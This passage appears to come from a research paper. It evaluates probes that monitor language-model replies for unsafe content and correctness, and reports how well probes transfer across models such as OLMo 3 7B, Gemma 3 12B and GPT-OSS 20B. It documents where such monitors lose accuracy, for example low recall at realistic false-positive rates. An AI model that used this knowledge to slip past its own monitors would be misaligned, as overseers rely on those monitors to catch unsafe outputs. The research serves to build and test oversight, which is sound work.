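On the safety datasets ToxicChat and BeaverTails, each model generated its own replies, and the probe predicted whether the judge model Llama Guard 3 would label each reply unsafe. These datasets therefore test response monitoring, but a high score shows agreement with one judge model rather than with people. On TruthfulQA, the probe predicted which of two answers was correct before the model had chosen one. Most of the loss there came from Llama 3.2 3B, which answered least accurately. Every transferred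 probe was close to chance on this model, although a probe trained on it worked well.

Results were less reliable on three models outside the original group. On ToxicChat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B, 0.726 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS 20B. On BeaverTails it ranged from 0.575 to 0.792, but these models wrote so few unsafe replies that each test set of 200 probably contained no more than about ten.

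Recall at a 10% false-positive rate also dropped more than AUROC when probes were transferred between models, and most deployed monitors need a much lower false-positive rate. The builder can start with a transferred probe while collecting labelled responses from the new model, but has to set the probe's threshold using the new model's own traffic.
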